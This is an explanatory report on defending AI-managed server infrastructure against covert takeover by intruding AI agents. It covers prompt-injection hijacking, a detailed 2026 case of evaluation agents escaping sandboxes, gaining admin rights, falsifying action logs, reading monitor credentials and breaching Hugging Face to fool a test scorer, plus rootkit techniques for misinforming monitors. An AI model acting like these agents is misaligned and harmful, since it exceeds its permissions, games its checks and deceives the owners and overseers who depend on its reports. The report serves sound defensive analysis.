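# Securing AI-managed infrastructure against covert takeover by another AI agent

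## What AI-managed infrastructure is and who might take it over

AI-managed infrastructure is computing infrastructure, such as a company's servers, networks and databases, that an AI system operates from day to day. The AI system updates software, changes settings, and monitors for faults and repairs them, work that human administrators used to do by hand or with fixed scripts. The spread of AI-managed infrastructure raises a security problem because a second AI system may get into it and stay there unnoticed while the owner continues to rely on the first.

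Both systems are agents. The word has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Here it means an AI model with tools and credentials that let it act on computer systems over many steps. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a person or program uses to prove its identity to a service. A privilege is something the service then lets that identity do, such as reading a database or restarting a server.

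An agent works in a loop. It observes a system's state, reasons about its goal, picks an action and uses the result in the next round. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) explains why this loop widens the security problem. If somebody tricks a chatbot, the damage usually stops at a bad answer unless a person acts on it. A tricked agent may change a setting or write a false note into its own memory, and later read either one back as fact.

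### A ticket seller's cluster

Suppose a company sells train tickets online. It rents 400 machines from a cloud provider and runs them as a cluster, a pool of machines that software treats as one large computer. The programs that run the company's business, such as the website, the payment service and the timetable database, are called workloads. A separate set of services, the control plane, assigns workloads to machines and controls who may do what. A break-in at the control plane is more serious than one at the payment service, because the intruder can replace the payment service instead of only stealing card numbers from it.

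Two agents look after the cluster. One is the managing AI, which deploys software and repairs faults. It closely resembles an existing commercial product, Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). According to Microsoft's documentation, that agent diagnoses a problem, chooses a remedy, checks its permissions, then either acts or proposes the action to a human, and verifies that the fix worked. It can run almost any administrative command that Microsoft's cloud offers, including those that grant privileges by assigning roles. It is limited mainly by the permissions the customer attaches to its identity, and a new agent starts with read access only. Microsoft also blocks it from deleting resources, accessing the vault where the customer keeps secrets, or modifying anything under an administrator's read-only lock. A log records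 each action with its trigger and result.

The ticket seller has adopted similar limits. Its managing AI can make routine repairs alone, but an engineer must approve any change to permissions.

The other agent is the AI monitor, a separate model that looks for signs of intrusion. It reads telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and traces that show what a system is doing.

| | Reads | Can change | Cannot do |
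|---|---|---|---|
| Managing AI | Source code, settings, telemetry, notes on past incidents | Starts, restarts, resizes and replaces workloads; edits settings | Delete stored data, open the vault of secrets, edit the log store |
| AI monitor | Telemetry from machines and workloads; every request to the control plane | Blocks a request, suspends a credential, wakes an engineer | Deploy software or edit settings |
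| Six on-call engineers | Everything in principle; in practice, mostly summaries from the two agents | Everything | Read more than a sliver of the telemetry |

Both agents depend on collectors, small programs on each machine that report what is happening there, and neither agent inspects a machine's chips or memory directly. In security engineering, the trusted base is the hardware and software that must be sound for a security claim to hold. For the claim that only approved software is running on the ticket seller's cluster, the trusted base includes the machines' chips and operating systems, the collectors, the control plane and the log store. If the company's evidence for the claim is that the AI monitor has raised no alarm, the trusted base also includes the monitor. Rootkits are programs that attack the trusted base by falsifying a machine's own reports.

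### How far companies have gone

In March 2026, Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 of these agents were working on its own services, had mitigated over 35,000 incidents, and were saving more than 20,000 engineering hours every month. These figures come from a product announcement, and Microsoft builds both the agent and the cloud it runs on, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of what is typical.

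Surveys of other companies give a more mixed picture. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40 percent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents of some kind, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an infrastructure survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. Ninety percent of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 percent hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Automation of any kind covered only 19 percent of the companies' IT operations.

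The most direct figures on unsupervised changes by AI agents come from a VentureBeat survey of 140 readers and panel members in August 2026, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). Twenty-seven percent already let some low-risk agents change production systems, the ones that serve real customers, with no human review. Another 20 percent were building towards it, and 35 percent ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The ticket seller is therefore ahead of most companies, but far from alone. Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing such changes or building towards them fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The fall is probably partly noise, because the two surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers, although it also appeared among respondents with the final say over AI purchases. Companies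 would have some reason to be cautious, since 61 percent of respondents whose companies test agents and other AI features before release had seen at least one pass its tests and then cause a failure that reached customers.

Security teams have also adopted AI. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 444 practitioners for its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026). It found that 79 percent of security operations centres (the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them) used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent had built them into a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) put active use of AI in security at 78 percent, up from 50 percent the year before. Thirty-nine percent said they used AI for automated incident response, and 7 percent described their deployment as fully autonomous. Only a quarter tracked recall, the share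 of real threats that the AI catches, so most of these teams could not say how much their AI misses.

Much of the demand for AI in security operations comes from the volume of alerts. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55 percent of security alerts were never investigated and only 2 percent of organisations fully investigated every one. Dropzone sells AI to investigate alerts and so has a reason to publish such numbers, but few people in the industry would find them surprising.

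### Three kinds of intruding agent

An intruding agent is one that gains or uses access that nobody authorised. Its origin largely settles what it holds at the start.

A human attacker may send the agent. Such an agent starts outside the cluster, with whatever the company exposes to the internet and whatever its sender has already bought or stolen, such as an engineer's password. It has to break in, so defenders can look for signs of a break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, states that malicious actors already build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. It is harder to say how often the resulting systems qualify as agents. In Bromiley's survey, 45 percent of organisations confirmed an AI-enabled attack in the past year and another 33 percent suspected one, but the category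 includes deepfakes and phishing emails.

The company may also have deployed the agent itself, for some other job, and the agent exceeds its task. Such an agent starts inside the network with a valid credential, and nobody has to intend any harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Agents can go much further. In a 2026 test, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to look for a benchmark's solution.

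A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that someone other than its owner now controls. The best-known route is prompt injection: an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent fails to distinguish them from its owner's instructions. The hijacker immediately gains all the agent's privileges and the trust that others place in it. In one scenario from the five countries' guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted identity. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges induces a program with high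 privileges to misuse them.

The Frontier Model Forum classes hijacking and misaligned actions as agent security and treats attackers who use their own agents as a separate subject. That division is reasonable for an AI developer, but the categories overlap for the owner of a cluster, since an attacker's agent may well get in by hijacking the managing AI. Defenders would then have no second account to find and could detect the takeover only from a change in the managing AI's behaviour.

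Research on these cases is uneven. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that had released code, data or other materials. The experiments concentrate on single agents and on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, with less coverage of threats that persist or involve complicated groups of agents. Practitioners seem to want more research. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank areas of work. Permission frameworks for agents came third for importance, and studying how AI systems might attack their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for firms that sell testing or oversight of agents, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

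### Breach, persistence and takeover

Reports of intrusions often fail to distinguish between breach, persistence and takeover, which call for quite different responses. A breach is any unauthorised access, however brief. If an agent uses a stolen key to read the ticket seller's customer list, and the key expires an hour later, the company has suffered a breach and possibly nothing more. Persistence is any means by which an intruder keeps access after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. Takeover means that the intruder can direct the system, deciding what runs on the cluster or who may do what, either because it holds the control plane or because it steers the managing AI that instructs the control plane.

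An intruder can persist in a system without taking it over, and a takeover can be brief. An intruder may keep a forgotten account on one test machine for a year and have no power over anything else. An intruder that steers the managing AI for ten minutes has taken over the cluster for that time, but loses control when the company resets the agent, unless it has already arranged a way back. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, matters because a longer stay gives the intruder more chances to turn a breach into something worse.

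A takeover is covert when the owner does not know that someone else can direct the system, whether or not the intruder is doing anything at a given moment. After an open takeover, such as a ransomware attack that locks every file and demands payment, the owner knows that something is wrong and can disconnect machines and rebuild. After a covert one, the owner keeps trusting the system. The ticket seller keeps feeding in card numbers, accepting the managing AI's reports and building new services on top, all of which enlarges what the intruder can reach. Covert takeovers are also very hard to count because undiscovered cases never enter the statistics.

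### Why an AI manager changes the problem

Deployment servers have held wide privileges for decades, and attackers have targeted them for that reason. A managing AI holds the same kind of privileges but takes instructions in ordinary language. It needs broad authority because faults can occur anywhere, and it has to read widely, including error messages and support tickets that outsiders can influence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent with write access across a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A fixed script could not have acted on such a request. At the ticket seller, whoever steers the managing AI can deploy software to 400 machines without having to defeat the control plane's own defences.

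Change is also constant on such a cluster. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a live service reaches 94 percent memory use at 3:47 in the morning, and the agent, in autonomous mode, restarts it while the engineers sleep. On a cluster that people ran by hand, an unexplained restart at that hour would have been worth investigating. Microsoft presents the agent's flexibility as its advantage over scripts, since the same symptom may lead to a restart one time and extra capacity another. That flexibility makes monitoring harder, because many detection tools learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. The five countries' guidance warns that an agent may act differently on identical prompts and that its logs are long and often repetitive.

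Meanwhile, fewer people are watching the machines. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to autonomous mode for the patterns they consistently approve, while keeping security alerts under human review. This is sensible for reliability, but people stop reviewing routine actions first, so only the AI monitor checks an unauthorised action that resembles a routine one. Approval steps do not fully solve this. The Frontier Model Forum raises the concern that some users click through them, leaving only the illusion of oversight. In a Riverbed survey reported by Pogorelec, 51 percent of companies said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability, and only 17 percent had a unified view across networks, applications, devices and cloud services.

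Some features of AI management work against an intruder. A managing AI that makes every change under one identity, with a logged reason, can leave a clearer record than a dozen engineers working by hand. Microsoft also says its agent can automatically correct configuration drift, meaning settings that have departed from their approved values. An agent that does this regularly may undo some of an intruder's changes without detecting the intruder. The clearer record helps only while the agent cannot alter it, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents to deny them write access to logs. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, advice that a company like the ticket seller has already disregarded.

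## AI agents that broke into live systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI itself had deployed the agents to take a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The intrusion is unusually well documented, with published accounts from both companies and a team of outside investigators.

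The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a given piece of software. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, a copy of Artifactory, where most of the problems began. Many of the agents shared one credential for the service.

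The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The research model ran about 95 percent of the agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

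### From a note in May to an outage in July

OpenAI dates the first stray file in the package service to April 20 and the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own, until the service became a message board. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break anything to post. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly through tips on the board.

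On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator rights over the package service. They then created their own accounts and gained a lasting ability to run code there, which gave them ways to keep control of the service. The people responsible for it did not know for nine days.

The agents' traffic grew so heavy that the service failed late on July 4, and staff restoring it found an intruder's accounts and settings. Over the next two days, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator rights and brought up a rebuilt copy. The rebuild also erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

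Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board using a different method. METR traced the main board to a single agent that knew nothing of any earlier board. That agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same package service, and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

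### The compromise of Hugging Face

On July 9 the agents took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was not affected. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

The break-in itself began early on Saturday, July 11, when an agent extracted production secrets from a Hugging Face server. Eleven and a half hours later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face machines, and less than 13 hours after that they had administrative access across several clusters. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face shut them out on July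 13.

Three days later, Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had detected the intrusion partly with its own AI, and it reported more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and its published software was clean. It did not yet know which model had attacked it. Its later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, a minimum because it includes only the actions that investigators could recover.

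METR found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board during the period under investigation. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

Hugging Face was the main victim. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. Its models had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations.

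### How OpenAI found its own agents

The agents remained active inside OpenAI after July 13. They had already planted a substitute software image in the package service, though OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model came across keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of a research cluster that day.

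An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 that day. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud vault, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, according to the table of events in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials against the monitoring, but by obtaining them the agents had reached part of the trusted base.

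At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on July 17, as a worried customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI announced the next day that its own models were responsible.

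Dwell times were much longer at OpenAI than at Hugging Face. Hugging Face ended the intrusion about two and a half days after its server first disclosed secrets. OpenAI took nine days to discover the June takeover of its package service, and noticed only because the service had crashed. After the agents returned on July 8, another eleven days passed before an alert exposed them. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face was defending production systems while OpenAI's agents were in a research environment with thinner monitoring, although that environment was where the dangerous agents were.

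### The missed warnings

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem long before July 19.

| When | Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
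| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | An administrator-level compromise of the package service | Took the service offline, closed the known route, rebuilt it |
| July 13 | Hugging Face | An intruder in several of its clusters | Cut off access, then disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security team | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Began stopping the runs the same day |

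Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". On June 27, OpenAI failed to act on signs it had detected. The monitoring tool worked, and responders correctly identified the source of the scanning and the message board. They then let the run continue, a day after agents had taken over the package service.

OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. One likely reason is that ExploitGym exists to make models hack things, so an alert about hacking from an ExploitGym run had an innocent explanation. An alert is easy to close when the agent it traces back to has a plausible reason for the activity, and the ticket seller's managing AI would nearly always have one.

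Different people also knew different parts of what had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not learned about the message board, or what it meant, from the late-May observation. They apparently had not learned about it from the June 27 findings either. The July responders therefore treated the incident as a server compromise. They closed the hole, reported the flaw to the vendor and restored the service, which is the right procedure for an ordinary software flaw. If they had known that agents had spent eight weeks using the service to pass notes and reach the internet, they would have had reason to expect the agents to try again by another route.

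The same research model was then put through the same kind of test again. It had been in training in the weeks when the first message board and the internet route were open, and OpenAI's later review found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced it. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Wiping the package service removed the messages but not whatever the model had learned about looking for them.

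Another gap was that OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. These monitors read the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and they already covered many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI states that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably broadly right, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI ran this test itself after the incident, and it says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour.

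An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself, because the June 27 alert was ambiguous and the run was allowed to continue. The most useful change may therefore be procedural. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says the earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

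### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR states that every redaction important to its conclusions is marked.

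OpenAI set the period for METR's review as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The review excluded the message boards that agents used during training in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes, and it had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out on the same day. These limits matter for the question of missed warnings, because the accounts of the late-May observation, the June 27 decision and the reasons the July 5 response fell short come only from OpenAI. Those accounts are unflattering enough to be believable, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed them.

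METR's first set of about 285 transcripts held only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. METR asked for more, and the final set captured over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. The extra material changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, in small tests that affected roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the falsification attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

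Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's widely repeated July statement had described the models as intent on stealing the test's solutions. The agents had little need of these because they had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. In an AI-assisted review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' past attempts. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting their false answers on the first evening.

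Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not released the prompt it gave the agents, which leaves open whether careless wording led to the attack. METR's description of the instructions partly fills this gap and makes that explanation less likely. The instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw in one target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task but continued anyway. A few declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

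The investigation's weakest point is that the three investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did so because most transcripts were far too long for them to read. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that these agents had misled its investigators. Findings about what the investigated agents intended are more vulnerable to this problem than the counts of messages and participants, which are fairly safe because the investigators could check them against the raw data.

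### How far the case can be used as evidence

The agents broke into other systems to pass a test, not to remain hidden in anyone's infrastructure. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do.

The agents' activity was also very conspicuous. By July 20, the part of the package service that held the main board contained some 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and METR estimates that fewer than 5 percent of the rest looked like ordinary use of the service. The agents also crashed the system they occupied, which an intruder trying to stay hidden would not have done.

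The agents also made little effort to hide from people, and generally left their reasoning where anyone could read it. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about human reviewers. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and wherever METR found a stated reason, it was to fool the test's scorer. Some agents did try to deceive people, including one that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. METR also cautions that its searches could have missed stronger cases.

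The test conditions further limit what the case can show. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, and some of their tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding its production instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Neither company describes an AI managing the systems that the agents entered, so the case cannot show how one would have fared.

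For these reasons, the incident is poor evidence of how well a monitor would detect an agent that was trying to avoid it. It is much better evidence about the defenders, because the agents held administrator rights over a shared service for nine days even though they had no plan to hide from its owner. A takeover can evidently be covert simply because nobody with the authority to act has put the signs together. There is little reason to expect that an agent trying to hide would be found sooner.

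OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators suggests it might be the last such warning we get.

### Other incidents

The July intrusion was the largest of several cases disclosed in 2026. According to METR's comments in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, though none of the cases described there approaches the July attack in scale. The Anthropic agents shared the July agents' motive of cheating on a task, which suggests that the July behaviour did not come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. In its Hugging Face investigation,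 METR reports that improvised message boards have also turned up among other companies' agents.

An earlier case involved ROME, an agent model that researchers at Alibaba built. The researchers wrote in their technical report that they first saw a burst of firewall alerts about traffic from their training servers, which they took for an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside attacker. The alerts kept recurring. When the team compared their times with the training records, it found that the model was responsible. The model had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, though its tasks called for neither. As at OpenAI, ordinary security tools detected the activity before anyone suspected the model.

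## Rootkits and tampered logs: how a monitor can be misinformed

Firewall alerts exposed ROME because the firewall reported traffic accurately. An intruder with enough privileges can change what a machine reports about itself, and a monitor may then keep receiving records that look normal. Rootkits, which do this, are named after root, the Unix account with unlimited privileges. AI monitors share this old problem and have a newer one, because an intruder may have written some of the text they read.

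### The layers of a computer

Software on a computer forms layers, each depending on the one below. Applications, such as the ticket seller's payment service, are at the top. Beneath them, the operating system shares out the processor, memory and disk. Its core, the kernel, keeps track of the running programs, or processes. Below the operating system, a rented machine usually has a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Firmware, the software stored in the machine's chips, runs first when the power comes on and loads everything else.

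The ticket seller's collector requests its list of processes from the operating system. The request passes through several pieces of software on its way to the kernel and back, and a rootkit that controls any of them can delete an entry from the reply. The collector then sends the AI monitor a false record, even though it is working as designed. A more capable AI model would not help, because the deleted entry would not be in its input either.

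Software can generally falsify the data that reaches the layers above it, but falsifying what the layers below it collect is much harder. A rootkit in the kernel can feed false data to every application on the machine, but it cannot fool a sound hypervisor in the same way, because the hypervisor does not rely on what the kernel reports. A sensor's position relative to the intruder therefore matters at least as much as its quality.

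The boundaries between layers can also fail. According to OpenAI, on July 9 one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. Ten days later, agents escaped from a container, an isolated compartment for one application, and took control of the machine it ran on. The agents could have tampered with any collector running on those machines.

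### Comparing two views of one machine

A defender can look for signs that a program is being hidden without knowing what the program is. Suppose the ticket seller gets two lists of the processes on one payment machine. The operating system provides one in response to an ordinary request, and a separate tool rebuilds the other directly from the machine's memory.

| Process | In the operating system's reply | In the list rebuilt from memory |
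|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Yes | Yes |
| Collector | Yes | Yes |
| Backup job | No | Yes |
| Unknown program | No | Yes |

Two processes appear in only one list. The backup job started in the half-second between the two scans, which explains the mismatch innocently. When the tool repeats both scans a minute later, the backup job is in both lists, or in neither if it has finished, but the unknown program is still missing from the operating system's list. Legitimate programs rarely hide like this, so the defender has good reason to treat the machine as compromised.

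*Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a Windows tool built at Microsoft Research to find hidden files, settings and processes. GhostBuster listed these items through the standard Windows functions, read the underlying records directly, and reported anything missing from the first list. It found the files hidden by all ten file-hiding programs in the team's collection, which together used six techniques. Scans for hidden processes took between one and five seconds. In tests on eight machines, the version that scans for hidden files on a running system raised no false alarms.

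One of the four process-hiding programs in the tests had removed its process from the internal list that GhostBuster normally relied on, so both views agreed and the comparison found nothing. GhostBuster detected the program only in an advanced mode, which read a different internal record that the operating system kept for other purposes. The method works only if the intruder has not altered both views in the same way, and a rootkit with enough privileges can always try to interfere with the deeper scan.

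For this reason, Wang and colleagues also offered a version that started the machine from a clean CD and examined the disk while the suspect software was not running. This version was harder to fool but less convenient. The longer gap between scans also produced some false alarms, mostly from log and temporary files that had changed during the restart. One machine had seven false alarms, and the others had two or fewer each. Virtual machines made this kind of scan easier. The team shut down an infected one, scanned its disk from the host and found all the hidden files with no false alarms.

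Comparing two views of a system at the same moment suits an AI-managed cluster better than the more common method of comparing a machine with its own past. Tools such as Tripwire take a snapshot of a system's files and flag later changes. This catches a wider range of malware, including programs that do not hide, but it also flags legitimate changes, as Wang and colleagues point out. A managing AI makes such changes all day, and they have little effect on a comparison of two simultaneous views.

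However, the comparison finds only what is hidden. If an intruding agent uses a stolen credential to start an ordinary-looking workload, that workload will appear in both lists. So will a legitimate process with malicious code running inside it. Wang and colleagues suggested combining their tool with a conventional scanner. In a demonstration, an antivirus scanner had the information to recognise a rootkit but missed it because the rootkit was hiding. When GhostBuster ran inside the scanner, it found the rootkit by detecting the hiding. At the ticket seller, the AI monitor could take the scanner's role, but it would have to recognise a hostile workload among thousands of harmless ones.

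### Watching from outside the operating system

Two years before GhostBuster, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* proposed moving the monitor out of the machine it watches. A monitor inside a machine can observe a great deal, but an intruder who takes over the machine can usually disable or mislead it. A monitor on the network is safer but can observe only traffic. The paper's prototype, Livewire, worked from the hypervisor, which can read all of a virtual machine's memory but is inaccessible to software inside the virtual machine.

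The hypervisor's view is complete but hard to read, because it consists of memory contents and processor state with no labels to show which bytes describe a process or a file. Livewire therefore included a translator that rebuilt the process list using details of how a particular version of Linux arranges its memory. A component called the "lie detector" then logged in to the machine, requested the same information through the usual tools and reported any disagreement. It worked especially well on the rootkits tested, because all of them could hide processes. Another component had the hypervisor block changes to sensitive parts of the kernel, which stopped every kernel backdoor tested from installing.

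All of this assumes that the hypervisor is sound. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that a hypervisor is simple enough for its makers to have a reasonable hope of getting it right, and cited two with about 30,000 lines of code each. That argument weakens as hypervisors grow. The translator is also a weak point. If an intruder rearranges the kernel's data in a way the translator does not expect, the translator can produce a false list from an accurate copy of the memory. Livewire protected some of the relevant data from changes, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that it left many sensitive structures unprotected.

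The ticket seller rents its machines, and its cloud provider controls the hypervisor. The company can therefore use this method only if the provider offers it, and the provider then becomes part of the trusted base. Some providers also sell virtual machines that encrypt their own memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. These protect the customer against a compromised hypervisor but prevent most of the inspection that Livewire relied on. A company may have to decide whether a compromised hypervisor or an undetected rootkit worries it more.

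### Measured boot and remote attestation

A different approach is to record what a machine loads as it starts. In measured boot, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The fingerprint goes to a security chip, which combines it with the value it already holds:

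new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined end to end. Software can add to the value in this way but cannot set it to a chosen number. The final value will be the same only if the same components load in the same order. A rootkit that loads during startup cannot remove its own fingerprint, because the chip recorded it before the rootkit ran.

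Remote attestation lets another computer check the result. That computer sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number together with its current value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The checking computer then verifies the signature and compares the value with a list of approved ones. It also confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so a recording of an earlier reply would fail. At the ticket seller, the control plane could withhold payment workloads and credentials from any machine that fails the check.

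The method is reliable only if nobody has extracted the chip's key, the first piece of measuring code is sound, and the approved list is right. Even then, attestation only identifies the software that was loaded. It cannot show that an approved program is free of flaws, or that nobody has changed it in memory since. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running kernel leaves the startup record unchanged. Wang and colleagues noted a related problem in 2005. Most Windows rootkits of the time attached themselves to the operating system as extensions, much as legitimate software did, without altering its own code. Comparing the operating system with a known good copy therefore revealed little.

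Every software update changes the expected values, so the approved list has to be updated too. If the managing AI does this when it deploys the updates, an intruder steering that AI could approve its own software, and every machine would still pass the check. It would be safer for a separate system to draw up the list from signed build records, though that moves some of the trust to the build process.

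### VoidLink and AI-written rootkits

Writing a rootkit used to take rare skill, but AI is changing that. The clearest public case is VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for Linux servers. On January 13, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) described its rootkits, implants and more than 30 add-on modules, which are designed to keep long-term access to cloud and container systems. A week later, the follow-up report *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the toolset, probably under one person's direction.

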